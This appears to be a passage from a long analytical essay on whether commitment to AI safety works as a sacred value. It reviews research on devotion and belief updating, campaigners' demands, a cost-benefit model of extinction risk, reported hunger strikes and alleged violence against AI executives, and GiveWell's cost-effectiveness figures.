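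Pretus, Harris and colleagues (2023) included fact-checks in *The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation*. According to PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study provides insight into misinformation sharing among politically devoted conservatives* (2023), Republicans fused with Trump were more likely than other Republicans to share misinformation, especially when it touched on sacred values. A fact-check slightly reduced sharing among Republicans but had no effect on those fused with Trump.

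However, people who share a false claim do not always believe it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that extreme partisans may spread a claim they can see is false to help their side. It adds that refuting a belief seldom makes people more convinced of it. Fused people do not resist every correction, either. The experiments in *The Misleading count* showed people how many users had marked a post as misleading, and fusion with a party or its leader did not significantly weaken the effect of this count.

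### Do people with extreme views update less?

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or neither are especially rigid. They listed 44 ways earlier studies had measured rigidity but could agree on only one as a fair test, which was whether people change a belief when they see evidence.

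Their two studies included 6,181 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the accuracy of political statements, such as a claim that the economy does better under Democratic presidents. They then read about university research supporting each statement and rated it again. Depending on the study and topic, between 54% and 68% of people moved towards the evidence, and between 11% and 25% moved away from it. The average shift was roughly 13 to 20 points.

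Political extremity made very little difference. People who were one standard deviation more extreme shifted 1.0 to 1.5 points less. For conservatism, the difference was about 1 point or less. These differences need not be bias, because people with extreme views may start out more confident and so have reason to move less.

These results make it hard to argue that strong political views generally close people's minds. They are less informative about devotion, because Bowes and colleagues measured how extreme people said their politics were and did not ask about sacred values or fusion. A devoted campaigner has far more at stake than someone who calls herself very liberal in an online survey. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to change their opinions, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

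### When caring is a reason to be accurate

High stakes can also make people more careful. Parents of a sick child want to know whether a treatment works because they care so much about the outcome. Hutmacher and colleagues treat wanting to be right and wanting to reach a particular conclusion as separate motives, so a person can feel both strongly. They also think people are more likely to reason towards a preferred conclusion when an attitude is central to their identity. On this view, people can hold a value sacred without becoming biased, though they might become biased if they make a particular belief part of their identity.

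How biased people are depends largely on whom their mistakes harm. A voter who is wrong about gun control will probably not change any law, but may lose friends by disagreeing with them. Someone spending a limited budget to prevent a disaster has more reason to want the truth, because money spent on the wrong danger does not help the people they hope to protect. Participants in most experiments lose nothing by being wrong, so the results may overstate the bias of people who have real decisions to make.

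Campaigners also have to argue, and arguing may affect them more than loyalty does. Little and Nunnari tested for bias by changing the order in which people received information, which should make no difference to someone who follows Bayes' rule. In their first study, Americans considered real ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading reasons for or against. Party endorsements influenced people, but had no more influence when they came first. They would have had more if loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons.

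In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. The gap was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. These people had no prior attachment to their assigned side, whereas a campaigner has usually chosen a side long before seeing new evidence.

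## Does commitment to AI safety show the marks of a sacred value?

No published survey seems to have measured sacred values or identity fusion among people who work or campaign on AI safety. Psychologists have asked members of the public whether their opposition to AI depends on its consequences, and a survey of alignment researchers covered their personalities and moral outlook. Neither shows what the AI safety community would refuse to trade. The remaining evidence is the community's public demands and actions, which are hard to interpret because people with very different motives can sign the same petition.

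### A checklist

The research on devotion suggests seven marks to look for. Each can be confused with something more ordinary.

| Mark | What would count as evidence | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of trade-offs | The person rejects a deal at any price | Holding out for better terms, or thinking the deal too dangerous |
| Outrage at offers | A larger material offer makes them angrier | Annoyance at an offer that seems insincere |
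| Insensitivity to quantity | They object as much to a small or unlikely harm as to a large or likely one | Believing that a small step leads to the whole disaster |
| Resistance to social pressure | They keep their position after learning that their own side has moved | Knowing more than their own side does |
| No acceptable way out | They reject any condition under which the campaign could end | Expecting that nobody will ever meet the conditions |
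| Fusion | They say that they and the cause are one and make each other strong | Pride in a job, or ordinary membership |
| Costly sacrifice | They go on paying a personal cost after their estimate of the danger has fallen | Paying the cost because the danger seems great |

Refusing every trade and growing angrier at better offers are much stronger evidence of a sacred value than insensitivity to quantity, which depended on how Bartels and Medin worded the question. Identity fusion should be measured separately because it only partly overlaps with sacredness. In the six studies by Martel and colleagues, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.26 to 0.66. Their questionnaire included statements such as "My position on gun control is non-negotiable", which would be easy to adapt for a survey of AI campaigners by replacing gun control with a pause in AI development.

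The questions also need to concern a value on which the camps differ. Almost everyone, including investors in AI companies, would refuse to sell the survival of humanity, so a survey about survival would find absolutists on every side. A proposal that one camp rejects and another accepts would be more revealing, whether the respondents are AI safety campaigners, AI optimists or climate activists.

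### How the public moralises AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and others, comes closest to a direct measurement. They first analyzed nearly 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common for AI as for vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Its use rose sharply after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT. But headlines show how journalists write about AI, and editors may choose moral language because it attracts readers.

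The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. Most opponents showed *consequence insensitivity*, meaning they said their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial. Most also said that the amount did not matter and that the practice would be wrong everywhere, whatever people there thought of it. In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses covered: art, companionship and legal work. Absolute opponents were a minority of the public even for the least popular use.

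People's answers about different uses of AI were so closely correlated that a single underlying attitude explained them best. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues interpret this as a general moral sentiment, since someone weighing risks and benefits should reach different conclusions about art and legal advice. But a general distrust of technology companies or a belief that AI does not work well could produce the same pattern.

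Research on military AI also suggests that general attitudes to AI need not be moral. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. The best predictor of support was how beneficial people thought AI was in general. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for weapons that kill with no human in control. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their own side needed it. People can therefore think AI is dangerous without thinking it should be forbidden.

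In the moralisation paper's strongest result, people who moralised AI more in a survey later used it less, even though using it would have benefited them. The researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days after the survey and gave them a grading task. An increase of one standard deviation in the earlier moralisation score was associated with 42% less use of AI. But participants might have disapproved of AI in the survey and avoided it in the task simply because they thought it was unreliable.

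People who moralised AI usually defended their view with practical arguments, so a campaigner's practical arguments don't prove that the motive is practical. The same is true of an investor who argues from economic growth. Such arguments may still be sincere, because a person can think something wrong in itself and also expect it to do harm.

Inzlicht goes further, arguing in the announcement of a talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), that moralisation "makes a person ignore evidence". The four studies do not establish this. Participants predicted how they would react to hypothetical benefits, and researchers observed whether they used a tool, but no study gave opponents new evidence and checked whether their beliefs changed. Inzlicht also takes a position in the dispute. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations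 That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI "normal technology", a description many people in AI safety reject. In her later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello grants that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is.

These percentages don't describe the AI safety community, because the researchers sampled the general public and asked about uses such as art and companionship, not about extinction. Someone who hates AI-generated art may never have thought about humans losing control of AI, and an alignment researcher may use chatbots all day.

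### The precedent of genetically modified food

Yoel Inbar, a coauthor of the paper, had already studied opposition to genetically modified food in the same way. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) surveyed 859 Americans. It asked whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". It also asked whether allowing twice as much would be any worse, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Of those who gave consistent answers, 64% were opposed, and 71% of these opponents agreed with the "no matter how great" statement.

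*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found even higher shares in national samples totalling 1,599 people. Among opponents, 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France said their opposition did not depend on risks and benefits. These people were also more willing than other opponents to take part in activism, so their answers were related to more than the survey's wording.

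But the statement is easy to agree with. When Scott et al. asked the same questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins, 72% of respondents qualified as absolute opponents. Few of them had probably thought hard about exceptions. Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students, and 14 said that no benefit could make it acceptable to eat tuna if the boats killed many dolphins. When the interviewer pressed them, 11 of the 14 thought of a benefit that would.

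Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, call such answers "empty absolutism". They argue that people who oppose genetically modified food think it is harmful, so when a survey asks them to imagine a version with great benefits and minor risks, they don't believe in it. They compare this to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal however great the benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because it harms children, and would find the supposed benefits impossible to imagine. In their reanalysis of the survey, perceived risk predicted support for restrictions more strongly among absolutists (coefficient of 0.56) than among other respondents (0.41).

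One reply is that a sacred value is a refusal to trade, and people may refuse because the harm is so terrible. Risk beliefs could also follow from disapproval, if people who already find modified food repugnant then come to believe that it causes cancer. This reply supports the concept of a sacred value more than it supports the survey question, which still cannot distinguish people who would ignore evidence of safety from people who cannot imagine such evidence. The problem matters even more for AI safety, because the campaigners' whole argument is about harm.

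A person who gives an absolute answer may also still be open to persuasion. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a conference presentation by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), reports that moral counterarguments can shift this kind of opposition. Many people who say that no evidence about safety would change their minds may be open to a moral argument.

### Bans, pauses and probabilities

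Campaigners' demands show whether there are conditions under which they would accept advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked companies to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and to develop such systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The institute's October 2025 statement went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which could be lifted if there were broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support.

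Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and Yudkowsky's *Time* article called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Yet Yudkowsky considered an exception for systems trained only to solve problems in biology, and said he would drop the exception if it complicated matters. That is how people treat a strategic rule rather than a sacred value. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training runs. This weighs one catastrophe against another, which people with sacred values are often willing to do.

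Whether campaigners demand a permanent ban or a conditional one is weak evidence of whether they hold a sacred value. Someone who thinks that nobody will ever make superintelligence safe has ordinary reasons to want a permanent ban. And a campaigner who would never accept superintelligence could still sign a statement that makes the ban conditional on "broad scientific agreement", because the phrase is vague enough that they could always deny the condition had been met. It would be more informative to ask campaigners in advance which experiments or safeguards would satisfy them.

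Support for slowing AI development extends beyond the protest groups. Cameron Berg, an author of the survey of alignment researchers, reports that respondents broadly supported pausing development or slowing it dramatically. He and his colleagues tried to predict who would support this from personality, values and *moral foundations*, which are broad areas of moral concern such as care, fairness and liberty. The liberty score was the most useful predictor. This suggests that support is related to moral outlook, but the predictors did not include respondents' estimates of the danger, which might have mattered more.

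Specialists also disagree about the danger and the remedy. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly disagreed. Others worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. When McLean asked what the movement had got wrong, some said it had fed a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, and others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause.

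In the experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, people punished others for merely hesitating over a sacred value. Open argument about whether a pause is a good idea therefore suggests a pause is not sacred to the community as a whole. But McLean chose his interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, was available. His sample probably left out many of those most likely to be absolutists.

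McLean also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe. People who hold something sacred often object to putting a number on it, so the habit of stating probabilities is evidence against sacredness. The evidence is slight because someone can estimate a risk without weighing it against other goods. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, for example, does not show how much of that risk he would accept in return for curing cancer.

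### Whether to work at an AI company

The dispute over working at AI companies is a better place to look for a taboo, because it involves an exchange of money. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that neither the company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Hubinger shares much of their fear but has stayed at Anthropic, and the same newsletter reports that he considers current models low-risk.

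People who defend staying at an AI company argue that safety researchers there can study its most capable models and press for delays. If they leave, the company may replace them with people who care less about safety. People who favor leaving argue that safety work makes the products easier to sell and that respected researchers give the company a reputation for caution. The researchers' salaries and shares also give them a reason to believe that the company deserves that reputation.

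Both sides say they want to reduce the risk, so their disagreement depends partly on factual questions, such as how often safety staff change what a company does and whether the company would slow down if enough of them left. Suppose a researcher thinks her safety work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two in a million, while the help she gives her employer in the race raises it by one in a million. She should stay, but if she later decides the second figure is three in a million, she should leave. Someone who regards any work for these companies as a betrayal would leave in both cases.

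A resignation alone does not show whether the person who resigned holds AI safety as a sacred value. It would help to know what could have persuaded Coxon to stay, and whether people who leave regard those who remain as mistaken or as tainted. The community does not seem to treat money from AI companies as taboo in general. The survey of alignment researchers counted employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as part of the field, and several of McLean's interviewees objected to reckless AI development rather than to all AI development. One of them, Adam Gleave, called it an open question whether "a reasonably careful AI company" would be enough to prevent a takeover. If it might be enough, working for a careful company is not forbidden in principle.

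A less flattering explanation for this tolerance is that a community whose members depend on company salaries has an interest in finding those salaries acceptable. The claim that they can influence the company from inside may be true, but it could also be a way of obscuring a taboo trade-off, like the evasions of the officials Fiske and Tetlock describe.

### Identity, pressure and sacrifice

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from within effective altruism, complains that people who once called themselves effective altruists now identify "solely" as people working on AI safety. This is ordinary identification with one's work, although it sounds like fusion. The essay adds that some of them want to build organisations and political alliances too large for "a niche ideology". People who drop a movement's label because it gets in their way are unlikely to be fused with that movement,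 but they may still be fused with the aim of preventing a catastrophe.

Evidence on social pressure is just as limited. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers overestimated how much their community values high intelligence and underestimated how much it values a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. They may also misjudge how many colleagues favour a pause. If so, an experimenter could tell them the true figure and see who changed position, without inventing numbers as the researchers in Barcelona did.

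Sacrifice is the easiest mark to find. Coxon gave up a job and a few campaigners have gone on hunger strike, but anyone who expects a disaster has an ordinary reason to do such things. Outrage that grew when a material benefit was added to a proposed compromise would be stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have tested AI campaigners for this.

### When enormous stakes look like sacredness

If human extinction is a serious possibility, ordinary cost–benefit reasoning can produce a refusal that looks absolute. Suppose Elena decides everything by weighing costs against benefits. She values a human life at $1 million and thinks that advanced AI would be worth $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. About 8 billion people are alive, so extinction would cost $8,000 trillion by her reckoning. If *p* is the probability that building advanced AI causes extinction,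 she should accept the gamble only when:

(1 − *p*) × $100 trillion > *p* × $8,000 trillion

The two sides are equal when *p* is 100 ÷ 8,100, or about 1.2%. Frank, by contrast, thinks nobody may gamble with humanity's survival for material gain.

| Risk of extinction | Expected gain | Expected loss | Elena | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 trillion | $800 trillion | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2% | $98 trillion | $160 trillion | Refuses | Refuses |
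| 1% | $99 trillion | $80 trillion | Accepts | Refuses |
| 0.01% | $100 trillion | $0.8 trillion | Accepts | Refuses |

At a 10% risk, an observer could not tell them apart. If a company promised Elena five times the benefits, she would still say no, because it would take almost nine times the benefits to change her mind.

A calculating campaigner's refusal becomes more stubborn if she also counts people who are not yet born. If extinction would prevent another 800 billion lives, her break-even risk falls to about one in 8,000. But she should then also count AI's possible benefits to those people. If the benefits grow in the same proportion as the losses, the break-even risk returns to 1.2%.

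Elena could even give all three answers researchers treat as signs of moral absolutism. She might say that no benefit could justify superintelligence because she cannot take seriously a version with minor risks, which is how Gray and Schein suggest such answers arise. She might say that the number of systems does not matter, because if one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, a second would hardly make things worse. And she would object to building it in a country where everybody approved, because the disaster would not stop at the border. A survey that copied the questions about modified food would classify her as an absolutist even though she holds nothing sacred.

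### Telling the two apart

The most direct test is to lower the estimated risk. Elena should be able to say in advance that she would drop her objection at about 1%. Her threshold should rise to about 2.4% if the expected benefits doubled. Frank would have no threshold, or one that did not depend on the benefits.

Real people with sacred values are less consistent than Frank, and many of the people Baron and Leshner studied relented when the risk was tiny. In one of their experiments, people responded about as much to changes in the probability of harm whether or not they had called the value protected. A campaigner who relents at a tiny risk may therefore still hold the value sacred. A more revealing test is to keep the risk fixed near the person's threshold and vary what they would get in return.

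The return could be a reduction in another danger. Suppose that building advanced AI carried a 1% risk of extinction but removed a 2% risk of extinction from engineered diseases. Elena would accept this trade. Frank should too, if human survival is what he holds sacred, because the trade would make survival more likely. If he still refused, he would be following a rule against building such systems, like the rules about actions that Baron and Spranca thought lay behind protected values. So two campaigners who both talk about saving humanity may disagree about this trade.

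An experimenter could also make an offer that wouldn't require the volunteer to accept a higher risk of extinction. Suppose a donor offers a PauseAI volunteer $200,000 to leave the campaign, enough to hire two equally good replacements. A calculating volunteer would gladly take the money and hire them, while a devoted one might be insulted. The calculating volunteer might also refuse if she feared that the news would embarrass the campaign, so the offer would have to be private. A real offer would be a better test than a hypothetical one, because many people in AI safety have learned to think in terms of cost-effectiveness and would know which answer a calculating person is supposed to give.

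The last test takes years. Forecasting studies can show whether members' estimates of the danger fall when the evidence is reassuring, but researchers would also need to record which policies the same people demand. Someone whose estimate falls from 20% to 15% can reasonably still want a pause, because both figures are far above Elena's threshold. But if their estimate falls to one in a million, and they expect great benefits from AI and still want the same pause, they have a reason other than the risk.

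## Hunger strikes, threats and violence over AI

A few people have fasted, gone to jail or allegedly turned to violence to stop AI. Of everything done in the dispute, their acts most resemble the sacrifices that researchers study among fighters. The acts differ greatly in whom they can harm, since a fast harms only the person fasting and a firebomb can kill a stranger.

### Fasts, blockades and arrests

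In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and other campaigners fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. A hunger strike is a sacrifice, but it is also a way of bargaining, because it makes the striker's sincerity hard to doubt and embarrasses the company.

Reichstadter had also taken risks to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In 2022, Goldman reports, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington. Fusion with one cause hardly predicts fusion with another, so a belief in civil disobedience may explain his protests for both causes better than fusion with AI safety does. According to UnHerd (2026), he and Sam Kirchner, the group's other founder, bonded over direct action.

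Stop AI's members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested Kirchner for this in February 2025. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* recounts that in November he, Reichstadter and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, were preparing for a trial over a blockade. In early December Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI's premises. These arrests are weak evidence that the protesters ignored consequences, because arrest may have been part of the plan. Stop AI drew on a classic handbook of nonviolent action that lists seeking imprisonment as a tactic.

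### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

Kirchner had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times, and his friends say they believed him. They also describe him as hot-headed and under strain from his conviction that AI would soon kill everyone. He often said that it could kill his sister.

In November 2025 Kirchner argued with other Stop AI organisers over the wording of material for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, says that Kirchner demanded access to its money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. According to City Journal, Stop AI said that Kirchner had wanted to buy a weapon, and that his statements made others fear he would use it on AI company employees. Hall recalls that Kirchner was apologetic the next day but said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

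Members called the police that day, and the group expelled Kirchner. When he later missed a court hearing, they went to his apartment and found it unlocked. He was gone, but his phone and laptop were still there. They called the police again and warned several AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors, after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". Police also responded to a report of a man making threats near one office, but it was unclear whether he was Kirchner.

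He was still missing in April 2026. Almost everything known about that week comes from his former colleagues, and he has not publicly answered their allegations.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before dawn on 10 April 2026. They say he then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. A gate at the home caught fire, but nobody was hurt. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) lists the California charges as attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. These charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges.

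He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, Newsday reports. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She says he was suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing covered by Courthouse News, she said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report.

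ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing on 8 July, where the court heard that the accused man's diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. The defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet decided whether the accusations were true. It was also uncertain whether he had acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that detectives were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf.

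Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that police have dealt with several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some had little to do with extinction risk. For example, one man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic staff was accusing the company of theft. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots into the home of a councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. A count of "anti-AI violence" that included all of these incidents would be a poor measure of violence motivated by concern about AI safety.

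### How the organisations responded

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute condemned it too. Any organisation that wants to survive will condemn such a crime, so what the groups did before the attack is better evidence of their norms.

PauseAI counts property damage as violence and bans volunteers from trespassing or blocking doors. It split with Kirchner and Reichstadter long before anyone accused Kirchner of violence. Stop AI accepted blockades but not threats. Moreno-Gama had joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

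Stop AI's warnings about Kirchner are the strongest evidence. The group reported Kirchner, one of its founders, to the police and alerted the companies it was campaigning against while the quarrel was still private. This brought it terrible publicity. Its members may have wanted to protect themselves from blame, but they could also have tried to do that by keeping quiet. Even City Journal, which argues that the group's beliefs give violence a moral rationale, credits it with raising the alarm.

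Enforcing a norm this way can also isolate a person. Kirchner first lost his place among PauseAI's more cautious volunteers, then the friends in Stop AI who had been telling him to calm down. The jihadist supporters in Barcelona were restrained by their community's views, but this can't happen to someone who has no community left. The groups could hardly have kept a man who had allegedly beaten a colleague, but expelling him did more to protect the organisation than to restrain him.

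### How the cases fit the theory

Kirchner's case fits the finding that threat leads fused people to violence only if they also believe violence is justified. He had feared extinction the whole time he preached nonviolence. According to Hall, Kirchner then lost patience with the movement's slow progress and no longer thought nonviolence was working.

Campaigners who avoid violence only because peaceful protest works better have a reason to reconsider when protest fails, unlike those who hold nonviolence sacred. Refusing to weigh consequences, which people usually cite as a danger of devotion, may therefore be a safeguard here. Killing one executive would leave several companies racing to build the same technology and would discredit the people trying to stop them, so the consequences hardly favour violence, but a desperate person may misjudge them.

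Nobody measured Kirchner's fusion with the cause or the group. His alleged attack on Hall could be read as a sign of fusion, because fused people may turn on members who seem to endanger the group. Hall thinks that the group's move towards a more hopeful message made Kirchner feel betrayed and scared. But people who are not fused with any cause or group also hit colleagues in arguments about money, and people can fear for a sister without being devoted to a cause.

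Moreno-Gama fits the devoted-actor account less well. Goldman reports that he posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years and had no role in the organisation. In December 2025 he wrote there that "it's time to actually act". These messages are weak evidence of a bond with a group, though he could have been fused with the cause, or with humanity, without being close to anyone in the movement. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, his illness may explain more than either kind of fusion. His beliefs about AI would still be relevant, because delusions often draw on what a person has been reading and fearing.

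### Reading fusion from a manifesto

Police say that Moreno-Gama was carrying a document about the dangers of AI, with a list of executives' names and addresses. Julia Ebner, a researcher on extremism, worked with Harvey Whitehouse and other colleagues to develop a method for finding signs of fusion in such texts. They look for language that treats members of a group as family, such as talk of brothers or shared blood, and for claims that the group faces destruction. They also look for dehumanising descriptions of enemies and for approval of violence. They compare texts by people who committed attacks with texts by people who did not, which shows which kinds of language distinguish the attackers.

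The method depends on that comparison, which a single document cannot provide. Investigators read Moreno-Gama's document because of what they believe he did, so the hostility in it is unsurprising. A fair test would need writings by people who were equally afraid of AI but attacked nobody.

One of the markers is also much less useful in this dispute. A nationalist who writes that his people face annihilation is saying something most of his compatriots would not. But many peaceful AI campaigners could have written "our impending extinction", the phrase prosecutors quote from the document, because they are campaigning about extinction. The "our" presumably refers to humanity, so it does not reveal a bond with a particular group.

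In the published extracts, the author approves of violence and says he must "lead by example" if he is going to urge others to kill. That suggests he wanted to prove his sincerity, which is different from feeling at one with a cause. Prosecutors chose these extracts to support criminal charges, and a person in acute psychosis may not write as he otherwise would.

Even a very accurate method would be nearly useless for picking out dangerous people in advance. Suppose it flagged 90% of future attackers and 1% of everyone else. Among 50,000 people worried about AI, two of whom would later attack someone, it would flag about two attackers and 500 people who would never attack anyone.

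### Does talk of extinction make violence predictable?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the movement, thinks the warning signs were obvious. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about extinction, also worried about violence from people in the AI safety movement. Torres told a reporter quoted by Futurism that this way of thinking can incline even people committed to nonviolence to wonder whether any measure might be justified.

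Some survey research supports this. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But the study again measured only stated support, and people who are angry at institutions in general may both fear technology and approve of violence. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* argues that belief in coming extinction can make almost any act seem justified, but concedes that few people hold that belief intensely enough to kill.

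Others put more weight on how rare such violence has been. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology by force from those that want regulation or a pause. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns may lead to more of it. Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore says that organised protest gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, though an organiser would be expected to say it.

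Campaigners spread alarm about AI, but so do AI executives, who have warned of extinction and mass unemployment. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) say that people can become desperate when they hear that disruptive AI is inevitable. If frightening talk about AI does raise the risk of violence, AI companies are partly responsible.

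Weiss-Blatt's and Sizemore's claims can both be true. Warnings could make violence more likely across the whole population while the protest groups make it less likely among their members.

### The base rates that would decide it

Any estimate of the movement's rate of violence must first count its members consistently. Moreno-Gama posted on a public server, so anyone who counts him as part of the movement must also count everybody else who ever posted there. The tens of thousands who signed up after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 should be left out of the count for the earlier period, because they joined months after the attack. The rate also depends on the population chosen. One attacker among 50,000 campaigners would be a rate 4,000 times higher than one among the roughly 200 million American adults who, according to polls, are concerned about AI threatening human survival.

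One event also provides very little information about a rate. If exactly one serious attack happened in a year, the long-run average could plausibly be anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

To test Weiss-Blatt's view, researchers would need to compare people who expect extinction with people of similar age, sex and mental health who do not. Otherwise they might blame the belief for violence that a troubled young man would have directed at some other target. Coxon's warning offers another test, because it suddenly exposed a large audience to talk of extinction. If such talk causes violence, threats to AI companies should have risen afterwards more than threats to other prominent companies, after adjusting for staff becoming quicker to report them.

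To find out whether the movement restrains people, researchers would have to compare its members with equally frightened people who never joined, and also follow people its groups expelled.

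## Cost-effectiveness thinking as a remedy

Effective altruism looks like the opposite of sacred-value thinking. Its members estimate what it costs to save a life, compare charities that do different kinds of good, and admire people who switch causes when the estimates change. Readers of Tetlock's hospital story disliked a manager who hesitated over paying for Johnny's transplant, but effective altruists would want him to hesitate, because the money might save several other children. Many people came to AI safety from effective altruism, and this habit may give them some protection against becoming so devoted to a cause that they refuse to calculate trade-offs.

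Student recruiters still introduce the movement with a comparison of this kind. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* describes a 2026 club meeting at the University of Pennsylvania. The club's president told newcomers that training a guide dog for one blind American cost about $40,000, while eye surgery for trachoma in Africa cost under $20, so the same money could keep 2,000 people from going blind. His figure is right only if every operation prevents a case of blindness, which is the kind of assumption effective altruists usually want to check.

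### A price for a child's life

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists rely on, publishes its comparisons. Its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) describes three uses for a $10,000 donation. Very roughly, the money could double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria.

To compare such outcomes, GiveWell assigns each a *moral weight*. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit. GiveWell (2025) lists sparing a child a lifetime of clubfoot at 30 units and saving a child aged one to four at 127.

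| What $10,000 buys | People helped | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of doubled consumption | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Correction of clubfoot | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| Prevention of death from malaria | 2 | 127 | 254 |

Cash does so badly here that the exact weights hardly matter. A donor would prefer it to preventing malaria only if she thought a child's life was worth less than seven and a half years of doubled consumption for one person. Treating clubfoot and preventing malaria are much closer. After a revision in 2019, GiveWell counted every life as 100 units, and at that rate treating clubfoot would score 240 and preventing malaria 200.

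GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the programme. A mosquito net costs about $6, but most people who receive one would not have died of malaria without it (GiveWell, 2021). At $5,500 a life, it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death.

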